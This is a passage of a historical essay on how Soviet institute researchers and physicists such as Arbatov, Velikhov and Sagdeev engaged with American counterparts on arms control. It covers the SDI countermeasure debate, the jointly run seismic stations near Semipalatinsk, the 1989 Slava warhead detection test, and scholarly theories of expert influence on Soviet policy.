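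Much of the argument was about a proposal that James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, had made early in 1974. He wanted to plan small nuclear strikes on selected military targets, so that a president would have choices short of an all-out attack. The Soviet speakers objected that a country under attack could not tell a limited strike from the first wave of a full one. They thought a war that looked controllable would look more acceptable. They also argued that a force built to hit Soviet missiles could become capable of disarming the Soviet Union in a first strike. Astafyev compared the idea to a duel in which each man aims only at the other's right hand. He said the people who aimed the real missiles were not listening to the seminar and "will aim at the heart."

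These were serious arguments, and some Americans made them too. One researcher from the USA Institute recalled that Washington had adopted a similar doctrine in 1962 and abandoned it the next year because it looked like preparation for a first strike. He asked why it had come back. The Soviet researchers evidently knew American strategic theory well enough to use it against American policy.

They were far less willing to apply it to Soviet policy. Thomas Wolfe, a RAND specialist on Soviet strategy, quoted Marshal Grechko's statements that Soviet rockets would strike American nuclear forces. Semeyko conceded this was Soviet doctrine for an all-out war, but said the Soviet Union had no doctrine of limited nuclear war. When the Americans asked about Soviet weapons, their hosts usually replied that the institutes existed to study the United States. Wolfe could not tell whether they were ignorant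 of their own country's programmes or wanted to keep the Americans on the defensive.

Semeyko revealed slightly more in private. He told Wolfe that the Americans were overreacting to new Soviet missiles that were still in early testing, and that American restraint would make it easier to get the Soviet bureaucracy to accept an agreement. Wolfe suspected a sales pitch, though Semeyko seemed sincere to him.

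Secrecy may also have deprived the Soviet side of its best evidence. Tsygichko's models of a war in Europe gave strong reason to doubt that small nuclear strikes would be militarily useful. But nobody in Foster's record cites the models, and Semeyko and Astafyev had probably never seen them.

Shulman asked the question that mattered most for SALT, which was whether "equal security" required equal numbers of multiple-warhead missiles, or whether the Soviet Union would accept fewer because it had more launchers and throw-weight. V. N. Krestyanov, of the USA Institute, asked in return what the Americans would offer. Arbatov said the Soviet lead in numbers disappeared if one also counted bombers. Wolfe noticed that Arbatov often answered questions meant for his colleagues, which discouraged them from disagreeing with him.

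Foster went home thinking that the Soviet side was in no hurry over arms control, and Shulman expected slow progress on SALT. Two months later Brezhnev accepted the Vladivostok ceilings. Four days with about 30 of the best-informed civilians in Moscow had given the Americans no warning of this. The Soviet researchers may have known it was possible and hidden it, they may have had no idea, or Brezhnev may not have decided yet.

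The two sides also had trouble with the term "throw-weight". Shulman reported uncertainty over how Americans used it and how it differed from "payload". The Americans cabled Washington for a definition to give their hosts, but Shulman said he could not understand the reply himself. The episode is weak evidence of Soviet ignorance, because a former special assistant to the secretary of state could not explain a term that was central to American complaints about Soviet missiles. Afterwards the two sides included strategic terminology in a list of subjects for further research.

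Shulman was the more generous judge of the institutes. In October he told American officials that their detailed knowledge of the United States had improved greatly in a few years, and that a speaker could understand more than a crude statement in a public session suggested. But he found their thinking about arms control reactive and unoriginal. They knew American strategic theory but had not worked out what equal security would mean in practice, or what a balance between two differently built forces might look like.

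Shulman also thought that both institutes had become nervous about letting their military specialists discuss weapons and doctrine. He linked this to the departure of V. M. Kulish, IMEMO's leading strategist, whom the authorities had moved to an institute that studied socialist economies.

Some of the Soviet participants still spoke frankly. Robert Legvold, an American political scientist, heard at least two of them admit that the Soviet Union was behind the United States in every important part of the strategic balance. Proektor's remarks startled some of his colleagues, who had apparently discussed the problem among themselves but never in front of foreigners.

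### What the USA Institute told the leadership

The USA Institute had been making a similar argument in confidential papers. Tarbeev (2025), in *The Issue of Arms Race Limitation in the Expert Memoranda*, studied the memoranda that the institute sent to the Central Committee in the late 1960s and early 1970s. In them, the institute argued for détente (the easing of relations with the United States) and for limits on weapons. It argued that the arms race placed a disproportionate economic burden on the Soviet Union and prevented badly needed reforms. It also argued that a continuing race might shift the strategic balance in the United States' favour, because the Americans had the stronger economy and better technology.

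A Politburo member could accept either argument without accepting Schelling's theory of stability. Even one who shared the General Staff's preference for a clear Soviet advantage could conclude from the memoranda that the Soviet Union was unlikely to get one.

The memoranda also recommended using American domestic politics, expanding public diplomacy and building ties with American society. They favoured a flexible policy that could survive elections and changes of president. This was sensible political advice, but it would not have helped Semenov with technical questions such as how to count missile launchers.

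The party leadership was divided over détente. Tarbeev finds that Arbatov, who had close ties to Brezhnev, Andropov and Gromyko, offered his institute's expertise to those who wanted better relations. The CIA had reached a similar conclusion in 1969, but named Kosygin and Suslov as the patrons. Its evidence included a conversation that January in which Arbatov told Robert McNamara that the Soviet decision to hold arms talks was controversial and that many of its supporters had only recently come round. The CIA thought Arbatov wanted to hurry the Americans into negotiations but was probably also reporting what the leaders he knew believed.

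Arbatov was still carrying such messages in 1977. On 10 April, less than two weeks after Moscow rejected Vance's proposal for deep cuts, he had dinner in New York with Shulman, who by then worked for the State Department. Shulman's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Arbatov explaining that the proposed cut in land-based missiles had looked one-sided. Arbatov said Moscow could have understood an attempt to move both countries towards more stable submarine forces if the Americans had not tried to do it so fast.

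Arbatov then suggested that the Soviet Union could accept somewhat lower totals if the Americans went back to the Vladivostok terms, as Kissinger and Brezhnev had developed them in January 1976, and included limits on cruise missiles. SALT II eventually included a lower ceiling. Arbatov also raised possible limits on flight tests and mobile launchers, and President Carter underlined both phrases in his copy. Arbatov worried that the planned meeting with Gromyko was not the best forum, because the talks needed people who knew more about the details of SALT.

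Shulman noted that most of what Arbatov said about the reaction in Moscow matched information from other sources, so in this case at least, Americans could learn something true about the Soviet position from him.

### Propaganda or expertise

Levchenko believed that Arbatov was deceiving the Americans who valued such conversations. In his account, the USA Institute served the International Department and Soviet intelligence. One of its deputy directors, Radomir Bogdanov, was a KGB officer who had run the agency's operations in New Delhi. KGB officers used the institute to collect personal and financial details about American visitors they might try to recruit. The International Department gave Arbatov instructions before each trip abroad, so his apparently candid remarks about hawks and doves in the Politburo were part of the deception. Levchenko said there was no evidence that Arbatov was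 a senior adviser to the leadership.

Some of this is specific and plausible, and Levchenko had served in the KGB until 1979. But he had learned about the institute from KGB colleagues and had not worked there. His report appeared a month after Brezhnev's death, and its purpose was to stop Americans from trusting Arbatov. It also contains mistakes, such as saying that Arbatov became director at 41, when he was 44. Levchenko conceded that no other organisation outside the KGB knew American society in such detail, and that the institute influenced Soviet leaders indirectly. The memoranda that Tarbeev studied have since weakened Levchenko's claim about Arbatov's standing.

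*In Memory of Georgy Arbatov (1923-2010)* (Trenin, Bubnova and Legvold 2010), a tribute by friends and colleagues, gives a different account of his institute. Dmitri Trenin credited Arbatov's generation with giving up party dogma and developing a new language for international affairs, which they tried to teach to the country's political and military leaders. Natalia Bubnova, who had worked at the institute, compared its role to that of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in Washington, which acted as a counterweight to the Pentagon and the CIA. This comparison is too generous, because the American agency's director led the delegation at SALT, while Arbatov had no comparable authority over Soviet negotiators.

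Both accounts can be largely true. A single conversation could give the KGB a profile of an American professor and Arbatov material for his next memorandum. Milstein's career in military intelligence made him useful as a strategist but also made the institute look like a front. The advice to make use of American domestic politics could have meant either propaganda or ordinary diplomacy.

The Americans at the 1974 symposium were not entirely independent either. They briefed their government on 18 October, and Foster sent copies of his record to the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

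A better test is whether the institute told Soviet leaders what it told Americans. On arms control, it largely did. Arbatov urged McNamara to support negotiations while his institute was making the case for them to the Central Committee. If the institute's talk of détente had been meant only for foreigners, it would have had little reason to argue for détente in confidential Soviet papers. This does not clear the institute of helping the KGB or make Arbatov reliable on other subjects. In 1982, for example, he told an American television audience that Moscow had no part in imposing martial law in Poland.

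### The next generation

Arbatov and his colleagues had mostly come to nuclear strategy from journalism, history or the armed forces, but some younger researchers began their careers in it. Andrei Kokoshin, born in 1945, trained as an engineer at the Bauman technical school in Moscow and then took a research degree in history. By the 1974 symposium he was an academic secretary of the USA Institute. During the 1980s he worked on the Soviet response to SDI with a group led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, and in 1992 he became Russia's first deputy defence minister.

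Georgy Arbatov's son Alexei (born 1951) chose the subject in his first year at university after reading Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, according to *Arbatov, Alexey G.*, a profile by the Russian research organisation PIR Center. He went on to IMEMO, where he completed a thesis in 1976 on American nuclear missile policy in the 1960s. In 1982 he earned a higher doctorate with a study of the strategic balance in the 1970s.

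He later joined the Soviet delegation to the START talks and took part in working groups on the INF Treaty. Unlike the senior members of the first SALT delegation, he had studied American nuclear policy since he was a student.

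## Velikhov and the Committee of Soviet Scientists

Alexei Arbatov and his colleagues could tell the party leadership what American strategists thought about a weapon, but they were much less able to assess whether it would work. In the 1980s a group of physicists in the Academy of Sciences could make that assessment and discuss it with Americans. Their leader, Evgeny Velikhov, advised the party on secret weapons programmes, held one of the Academy's highest posts and had influence with Gorbachev.

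Velikhov and the people who worked with him wrote most of the history of the committee. The newest account is *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (2026), by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, who hope it will encourage younger physicists to look for similar opportunities. All three were central to the story, so it helps to compare their account with Soviet documents and with what they wrote at the time.

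### Velikhov's position

Velikhov, born in 1935, trained as a physicist at Moscow State University and the Kurchatov Institute, the main Soviet centre for atomic research. In their obituary, *An appreciation*, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) write that he was 30 when he set up his own installation outside Moscow, which worked on generating electricity from hot ionised gas and soon had several hundred researchers. He joined the Academy in 1974 and became a vice president in 1978. He also ran the Soviet fusion programme. His predecessors in these two jobs, Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, had heard the American case against missile defence in the 1960s.

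The Central Committee asked Velikhov's advice on new weapons partly because he had developed high-powered lasers. He recalled in 1989 that Soviet designers had been proposing such weapons for years (Velikhov, in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*). In the late 1960s some of them wanted to destroy incoming warheads with lasers or particle beams. The government paid for the research but stopped it around 1972, after Yuli Khariton, a leading weapons scientist, insisted on a frank written critique. Around 1980 the rocket designer Vladimir Chelomey went directly to Brezhnev with a plan to put interceptor missiles in orbit. Velikhov took part in the review that rejected the plan, which was chaired by a deputy defence minister. He called these episodes "vaccinations". By the time Reagan announced SDI in March 1983, Soviet physicists had argued in secret about much of what it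 would contain.

In December 1984 Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev, then a rising member of the leadership, on a visit to London. According to the 2026 article, he became Gorbachev's close adviser after they returned, though a caption in the obituary calls the two men friends from their student days. Von Hippel (2021), in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, says that Velikhov's American contacts had never heard of Gorbachev and could only hope that the Soviet scientists were influential.

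Few other people in Moscow could have played this role. Khariton knew more about nuclear weapons, but he directed a secret laboratory. Sakharov had the knowledge and the reputation, but he was in internal exile from 1980 to 1986. Georgy Arbatov knew the leaders and the Americans but could not assess a laser, and the generals who could were not free to discuss it with foreigners. Velikhov was probably able to play the role because he worked on fusion, an open field in which Soviet and Western laboratories collaborated. Although he knew military secrets, he had an ordinary reason to visit Princeton. His influence depended heavily on Gorbachev's trust, whereas Keldysh, Brezhnev's scientific adviser, had held a seat on the Big Five.

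### The Committee and its American partners

Less than a month after Reagan's speech, members of the Academy met to discuss SDI. Velikhov recalled that the discussion was difficult because secrecy rules and the lack of a government position kept them from using all their arguments. That spring he formed the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. He told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists about arms control, himself included. He also wanted to reopen the old dialogue with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would try to persuade Washington, through American colleagues, that missile defence was a mistake (von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*).

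Most of the members were senior Academy scientists. Velikhov had three deputies:

- Roald Sagdeev, a plasma physicist who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute and later succeeded Velikhov as chairman
- Sergei Kapitsa, an accelerator physicist who presented a popular science programme on television
- Andrei Kokoshin of the USA Institute, the engineer turned historian

All four spoke fluent English. Kokoshin was the only one whose job was to study military policy, and he gave the physicists access to the USA Institute's knowledge of American strategy.

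One of the Soviet scientists' two main American partners was the National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control. Its members included the physicists Richard Garwin, Wolfgang Panofsky and Charles Townes, and several members had advised the US government on nuclear weapons. From June 1981 the committee met a Soviet group led at first by Inozemtsev of IMEMO and from 1982 by Velikhov. Garwin taught the Soviet physicists a good deal about the weaknesses of the American missile defence proposals.

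These meetings also covered anti-satellite weapons. In August 1983 the Soviet Union stopped testing them and proposed a treaty to ban them. The proposal drew heavily on a model treaty that Garwin and another American physicist had drafted. Von Hippel credits the discussions between the two academies with helping to persuade Moscow to take both steps. Podvig partly agrees. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, a study based on internal Soviet documents, he describes them as both a continuation of earlier Soviet efforts and a reaction to the scientists' campaign.

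The Federation of American Scientists, the other partner, was a small private organisation and could be less formal. It had joined a partial boycott of Soviet science, mainly over the treatment of Sakharov. But after answering the Committee's letter about SDI, it accepted an invitation to visit in November 1983. Velikhov, wearing a Princeton tie, met the Americans at the airport. The following month he testified in Washington, at Senator Edward Kennedy's invitation, about the possible effects of nuclear war on the climate. The Committee also sought out Americans who disagreed with it, including Edward Teller, the physicist whose ideas had helped inspire SDI.

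The Committee was more independent in its technical work than in the interviews given by its chairman, Velikhov, who still spoke in public as a Soviet official. In December 1986 he told an American interviewer that the Soviet Union had no private arms industry and so no real interest group favouring an arms race (WGBH's *Interview with Evgeny Velikhov, 1986*). He must have known better, having sat on the reviews of Chelomey's plan and others like it. He also defended a disputed Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that his government later admitted violated a treaty.

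### The case for not copying SDI

Supporters of SDI hoped to destroy missiles soon after launch, partly with lasers on satellites. In 1984 a group under Sagdeev and Kokoshin argued that the Soviet Union should make an "asymmetric response". It did not need to build such a system itself, they said, because it could defeat one with countermeasures that cost far less. The group published a longer version of the argument as a book in Russian and English in 1986.

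In *The strategic offense initiative*, the historian Westwick (2008) lists spinning missiles, faster-burning boosters and decoys among the countermeasures that Soviet scientists proposed. An example with invented numbers shows how the first two would work. Suppose that 1,000 missiles rise together and burn for 200 seconds, and that a laser satellite needs two seconds to destroy each one. One satellite can then destroy 100 missiles, so the defender needs ten within range. Satellites keep moving, and if only one in ten is within range at any moment, the defender has to put 100 in orbit. Spinning the missiles would lengthen the two seconds and faster-burning boosters would shorten the 200, so either would increase the number of satellites needed.

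Now suppose the attacker fits engines that burn out in 100 seconds. The missiles also spin, so the laser has to heat the whole circumference rather than one patch, which takes six seconds. Each satellite can destroy only about 17 missiles before their engines burn out, so the defender needs 600 satellites instead of 100. The attacker could also shoot at the satellites, which would be large and follow predictable orbits.

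New engines for 1,000 missiles are expensive too, and in 1984 nobody knew what a laser satellite would cost. But the argument only required each countermeasure to cost less than the defender's answer to it. The scientists worked from rough calculations and descriptions of SDI in American magazines such as *Aviation Week*. Their sources were much like the USA Institute's, but they knew enough physics to check what they read. Soviet scientists had never before published a technical discussion of possible future weapons. Some angry citizens wrote in to demand that the scientists be prosecuted for revealing how the Soviet Union would defeat SDI.

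The same group also gave the leadership reason to fear a space-based system. Westwick found that the group's 1983 draft described such a system as a possible first-strike weapon, and that the published report had a chapter on attacking ground targets from space. Garwin, Townes and another colleague examined this danger for the State Department in March 1986 and concluded that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. Sagdeev later said that if the Americans had oversold SDI, "we Russians overbought it."

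The Military-Industrial Commission also appointed Velikhov to lead a secret study of SDI by a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives. The group concluded that even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely to be deployed before about 2000. Podvig thinks the group's conclusions were almost certainly very close to those of the Committee's public reports, which suggests that the Committee was telling foreigners roughly what its chairman told his own government.

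The arms industry still pressed its case, and in July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the leadership approved two large research programmes on missile defence and space weapons, without committing itself to deploying anything. Podvig notes that the internal studies had themselves recommended more research on beam weapons, which may have helped the industry make its case. In practice, an asymmetric response meant new missiles and anti-satellite weapons rather than disarmament.

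### The seismic stations near Semipalatinsk

In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing among other things that nobody could verify a halt. At a conference in Copenhagen that autumn, Velikhov suggested to von Hippel that a private group might install its own instruments in the Soviet Union.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had a similar idea for a different reason. He wanted to detect small tests that the American government kept secret, but thought nobody would pay for stations in Nevada alone. In January 1986 he showed Vitaly Churkin, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, a proposal for stations in both countries. Churkin insisted that the proposal also call on Reagan to join the moratorium, which made it useless (CNDSI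 Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026)).

The scientists were easier to deal with. In April von Hippel exchanged polite statements with Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, and then went to see Velikhov, who asked at once whether he had any good ideas. They arranged a workshop in Moscow for May 1986. (The 2026 article gives the year as 1985 in one place, which must be a mistake because the moratorium had not yet begun.) Two of the three proposals at the workshop needed the American government's cooperation, so only the NRDC's could go ahead. Velikhov signed the agreement for the Academy, and Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, signed for the Americans. They agreed to set up three jointly run stations around each country's main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan and in Nevada.

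DeWind and Cochran raised half a million dollars from each of three foundations almost immediately. When the Americans reached Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment, Velikhov was in hospital and they had no permission to go to Kazakhstan. They were able to go after Cochran agreed to a memorandum which said that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success" of the research. The team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began measuring at a temporary site about 180 kilometres from the test site.

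Velikhov wrote that the work started a week before final permission arrived. Cochran says that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. Velikhov also told von Hippel that several Politburo members objected when he briefed them, and that when Gorbachev asked whether to go ahead, he replied that the Americans were "already here". That story comes from Velikhov himself, but in all the accounts he acted first and settled the permissions later.

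The seismologists began with portable instruments on a granite outcrop and later put permanent ones in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from the noise at the surface. They chose seismometers that could record higher frequencies than those normally used to study earthquakes, because a small explosion produces relatively more high-frequency waves than an earthquake does. An explosion releases its energy in an instant from a small space, while an earthquake comes from a fault that slips over a longer time and distance.

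A Norwegian recording from 14 September 1979 shows the difference. Only a magnitude-5.8 earthquake near the Aleutian Islands is visible between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz (cycles per second). Between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz, the earthquake fades and a half-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometres away, stands out. Von Hippel described it in 2013 as a chemical explosion and the 2026 article calls it a nuclear test, but the point about frequencies holds either way.

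High frequencies fade faster with distance because a wave loses some energy in every cycle, and a 20-hertz wave goes through ten times as many cycles as a 2-hertz wave over the same distance. This is the main reason for putting stations inside the country. In September 1987 the two teams set off three chemical explosions near the Soviet site to test the stations' sensitivity (Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*). A 10-ton explosion was detectable 650 kilometres away, with a signal above the noise from about 0.7 to 28 hertz. In the United States, the same size of explosion was detectable at 300 kilometres.

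Ten tons is a hundredth of a kiloton, so these stations were far more sensitive than the system the Geneva experts had designed in 1958. But if a cheater could muffle a test by the factor of 300 that American scientists had suggested in 1959, a 3-kiloton explosion would look like a 10-ton one. Von Hippel and his co-authors consider that factor exaggerated, but the experiment did not show how well the stations would detect a muffled test, or one at another site. Detecting an explosion also would not prove that it was nuclear, since mines use large chemical explosions too. The private agreement gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious site.

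The political result was clearer. Soviet leaders had resisted foreign control posts since the 1950s, and now Americans were operating instruments near the main Soviet test site. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also refrained from them. A congressional aide who worked on the measure said the vote surprised even supporters of a test ban (Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*). The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992.

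The Reagan administration took much longer to let Soviet scientists work in Nevada, where the stations opened only in April 1988. An aide to Richard Perle, the Pentagon official responsible for arms control policy, later admitted that his office had made verification its main public objection to a test ban because the issue was such a "showstopper". Officials who wanted to keep testing new weapons would still have opposed a ban even if better seismometers had made it verifiable.

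### The warhead on the *Slava*

By 1988 the START negotiators had a similar problem with cruise missiles on ships. The Soviet Union wanted to limit the nuclear-armed missiles. The American government replied that nobody could tell these from conventional ones without intrusive inspections, and the US Navy refused to let Soviet inspectors aboard or to say which ships carried nuclear weapons.

Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a nuclear warhead. Valeri Barsukov, who directed a geochemistry institute, claimed that his instruments could find one from kilometres away. In December 1987 Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without going aboard. Two months later, at a workshop in Florida, the Committee presented a paper in which it found no technical basis for this statement. Few Soviet organisations would have contradicted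 the general secretary in front of Americans. In a joint study, the Committee and the Federation of American Scientists estimated the range at tens of metres.

Velikhov and Cochran decided to test this on a real warhead. Khariton objected strongly, but Gorbachev ordered the military to provide one, according to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran, 2011). On 5 July 1989, American and Soviet teams boarded the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. The navy had emptied all but one of the ship's 16 missile launchers, and the remaining missile had a nuclear warhead.

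The Americans brought a germanium detector, which can identify radioactive materials by precisely measuring the characteristic energies of their gamma rays. They placed it on top of the launcher, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead, and detected uranium-235 at 186 kiloelectronvolts and plutonium-239 at 375 and 414 (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, *The Black Sea Experiment*, 1990). They also found traces of uranium-232, which meant that the Soviet Union had reused uranium from its reactors to make weapons. A KGB officer stood by to enforce a ten-minute limit, but they collected data for about 24 minutes by adding "calibration" periods.

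A detector of this kind has to be within about a metre of the warhead. The Kurchatov Institute's instrument worked from much further away because it counted neutrons. Plutonium for weapons contains a little plutonium-240, whose atoms sometimes split on their own and release neutrons that can pass through the launcher. A helicopter carried helium-3 counters with a total area of 2.5 square metres slowly past the ship, while a second helicopter did the same at a greater distance. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (2009), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, a reprint of their 1990 report, give the results for the part of the ship where the missile was:

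| Distance from the ship | Neutrons per second above background | Needed for a detection |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 metres | 6.87 | 2.49 |
| About 76 metres | 2.92 | 2.73 |

The result at 30 metres is very strong, but the one behind the often quoted range of 70 metres is marginal. Neutrons spread out as they travel, so the signal should fall with the square of the distance. A count of 6.87 at 30 metres should drop to about 1.1 at 76 metres, which is well below the threshold and close to the one neutron per second that Fetter and von Hippel reported. The second helicopter may have been lucky, or the distances may have been imprecise. The helicopter spent only eight seconds passing that part of the ship, and a longer measurement would have been more reliable. The designers claimed a range of 100 to 150 metres but did not demonstrate it that day.

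Two other Soviet instruments failed to find the warhead. One, on a vessel alongside, could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radioactivity of the ship's steel. The other belonged to Barsukov's institute and stayed on shore. A few days earlier, in port, it had reportedly located the warhead from 40 feet, far less than a kilometre.

Belyaev and his colleagues revealed that the Soviet navy had flown the helicopter system past American and other NATO ships in 1978 and 1979 and had detected nuclear weapons on some of them. So Gorbachev's claim had some basis, although the system's range was very short. It is unclear whether the Committee's scientists knew about the system when they wrote their paper. If they did not, secrecy had kept even these well-connected physicists from knowing what their own navy could do.

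The test proved that inspectors with access to a launcher can confirm that an unshielded warhead is inside, and that a helicopter can do so from a short distance. It was an easy case, however, because the launcher stood in the open above the deck, everybody knew where the warhead was, and nobody had to work out whether a missile was nuclear or conventional. The two teams agreed that shielding or a nearby reactor could make a warhead extremely hard to detect. A navy could also keep its warheads on shore until a crisis. Cochran (1989), in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, therefore proposed adding detectors at missile-loading sites, seals on launchers and surprise inspections.

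The teams also disagreed with others about whether such measurements reveal too much. The Americans concluded that a short measurement from a few positions would not reveal a warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories disputed this. According to Cochran, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California compared the data with American designs and worked out the warhead's general type.

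START did not limit these missiles. The two governments instead agreed in 1990 to a separate political limit of 880 each, and in the autumn of 1991 Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take them off their ships. They did this without a verification system.

### Dismantling warheads

The joint study of detectors was part of a larger project that Sagdeev and von Hippel had started in 1987. About 20 American analysts took part, along with six physicists from Sagdeev's institute and four analysts from Kokoshin's department. They worked on a gap in the treaties, which did not require either side to destroy warheads. SALT had counted launchers, and the INF Treaty required missiles to be destroyed but let each side keep the warheads. A Reagan administration official told the Senate that checking the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive.

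The group proposed ways for inspectors to confirm that a country had eliminated its warheads and put the nuclear material under safeguards, without seeing how the warheads were built. Congress ordered the Department of Energy to study the question. In its report, the department did not dispute the method but questioned how useful it would be if nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had to begin with.

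Steve Fetter, who had also worked on the *Slava* measurements, had part of an answer. All Soviet plutonium came from reactors built with graphite, and the neutrons that turned uranium into plutonium also changed trace elements in the graphite. A graphite sample therefore shows roughly how many neutrons passed through it over the reactor's lifetime, and so how much plutonium the reactor made. Inspectors could compare this estimate with the government's declaration, though it would not show them where the plutonium was now. An American laboratory later confirmed that the technique was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it.

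The Committee also worked on strategic theory. In one report, it examined whether the nuclear balance would be stable if both sides cut their arsenals to 5 per cent of the existing level. It concluded that the balance could be stable, but only if both countries moved to single-warhead missiles. The worked example about multiple warheads shows the same thing, and by the late 1980s Soviet scientists were publishing it themselves.

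Sagdeev and von Hippel also founded a journal, *Science and Global Security*, with the Princeton physicist Harold Feiveson as editor. The first issue appeared in October 1989 with articles on dismantling warheads and on cruise missiles at sea, and the American and Soviet reports on the *Slava* followed in 1990. The journal later published a study in which Podvig is sceptical about how much the scientists restrained the Soviet arms industry.

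By then the Committee had permission to employ 17 full-time researchers. In September 1989 it helped run an eight-day school on arms control and other global problems for 24 Soviet physics students and a smaller number of foreigners. Velikhov and Sagdeev had less and less time for the Committee because both had become involved in Soviet politics. That November, von Hippel wondered whether much younger professionals could take over from what he called "high-level and talented amateurs".

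## Whether the experts changed Soviet policy

By 1990 Soviet leaders had limited missile defences, stopped nuclear tests for a time and let Americans measure a warhead on a Soviet cruiser, all of which scientists and institute researchers had urged them to do. But the leaders may have wanted to take these steps anyway, or may have had no better option.

Political scientists disagree about how much the experts mattered. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate a treaty on intermediate-range missiles without first settling the dispute over SDI. This decision is a good test of the competing explanations because it is better documented than most.

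### How ideas might have reached the leadership

Emanuel Adler's explanation, in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes a kind of evolution in three steps. In the first, innovation, American strategists and scientists built theories of how a nuclear war might start and how governments could avoid it. They belonged to several factions that shared common ground against their intellectual rivals. In the second, selection, the American government chose their ideas as the basis for talks with the Soviet Union. In the third, diffusion, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the ABM Treaty. If Adler is right, Soviet reasoning should have come to resemble American reasoning after the specialists met, and Soviet leaders should have used that reasoning when they explained their decisions to one another.

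The vocabulary did spread, though slowly. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an article on the START talks, shows that Soviet negotiators rarely spoke of strategic stability before 1983 and preferred the slogan "equality and equal security". They took up the American term during their campaign against SDI. In April 1983 a group of Soviet scientists wrote in *Pravda* that SDI would destabilise the strategic balance, but Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, had made much the same argument two weeks earlier. By January 1985 both governments had named strategic stability as an aim of their new talks.

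The ideas behind the word may have had Soviet origins as well. By October 1967 a scientific committee of the Military-Industrial Commission had concluded that a nationwide missile defence would not work, and the government dropped Avrora, a project to build one. Mozzhorin, the missile institute director, recalled telling Brezhnev that only a guaranteed retaliatory strike would deter an attack and keep the peace. His argument resembles Schelling's, but his institute had been studying whether Soviet silos could survive American multiple warheads. Specialists who face the same weapons can reach the same conclusion independently, so a resemblance between Soviet and American ideas is weak evidence that one side learned from the other.

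Matthew Evangelista is more interested in how an idea gets past the institutions that oppose it. In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), he argues that an international community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in Moscow in the 1980s on nuclear testing and missile defence. The Soviet state was highly centralised, so outsiders had very few ways to influence policy, but once they had persuaded the leader, he could impose the policy on everyone else. After 1989 power was less concentrated, and the same people could promote their ideas more freely but got fewer of them adopted. Evangelista's explanation implies that experts succeed through one or two powerful patrons, that policy then changes fast, and that ministries which object are overruled.

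Jeffrey Checkel gives more weight to timing. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) places him among the scholars who see experts as "entrepreneurs" of ideas. In this view, when a crisis discredits the old policy, someone with a new policy ready can win over the leaders. Checkel argues that researchers at IMEMO had worked out much of Gorbachev's foreign policy years before he took office, but nobody in power had been willing to use it. If this is right, the idea should be much older than the decision, and its sponsor should have become close to the leadership shortly before the decision.

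In *Political learning by doing* (1994), Janice Gross Stein argues that Gorbachev had few settled views on security, listened to experts and wanted a new policy because he was committed to reform at home. In her account, he learned mostly by trying something and seeing it fail. If so, his policy should have changed soon after a failure, whether or not an expert had recently made a convincing case.

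### Economic decline and American advantage

Brooks and Wohlforth accept that ideas had some effect but think most scholars exaggerate it by paying too little attention to the Soviet economy. Which adviser leaders hear matters much less when their country's situation leaves them only one or two reasonable choices, because any competent adviser will then recommend something similar. They conclude that Soviet leaders in the 1980s were under more pressure than earlier studies had assumed, both from the country's decline relative to the West and from changes in how the world economy organised production. In their view, much of the apparent influence of new ideas reflected this pressure.

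Their test is whether the "old thinkers" also came to accept retreat. These hard-line officials could see the economic decline but resisted the new ideas or never encountered them. If they accepted retreat, the decline was probably enough to produce it. If they did not, somebody had to change Soviet minds.

*Negotiating Primacy* goes further and treats the theory of stability as a bargaining tool. By American estimates, in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had 24 per cent on land-based missiles and 50 per cent on submarines. American officials defined the most dangerous weapons as large land-based missiles with several warheads, so the burden of cuts fell on the Soviet Union. A Soviet general complained that the Americans had "discovered a new concept of stability, namely, Soviet heavy missiles". Admiral William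 Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, privately told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

The table compares the positions that the two governments took in 1985, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, with what they accepted in 1991.

| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | Outcome, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between offensive cuts and space weapons | None | Essential | None; Moscow declared that it might leave START if the United States left the ABM Treaty |
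| Heavy land-based missiles | Cut more than other weapons | No special cuts | Soviet total halved from 308 to 154 |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban those with ranges over 600 km | Outside the treaty, with a separate pledge on numbers |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban those with ranges over 600 km | Allowed; an American B-52 that could carry 20 counted as 10 |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban | Allow | Allowed |

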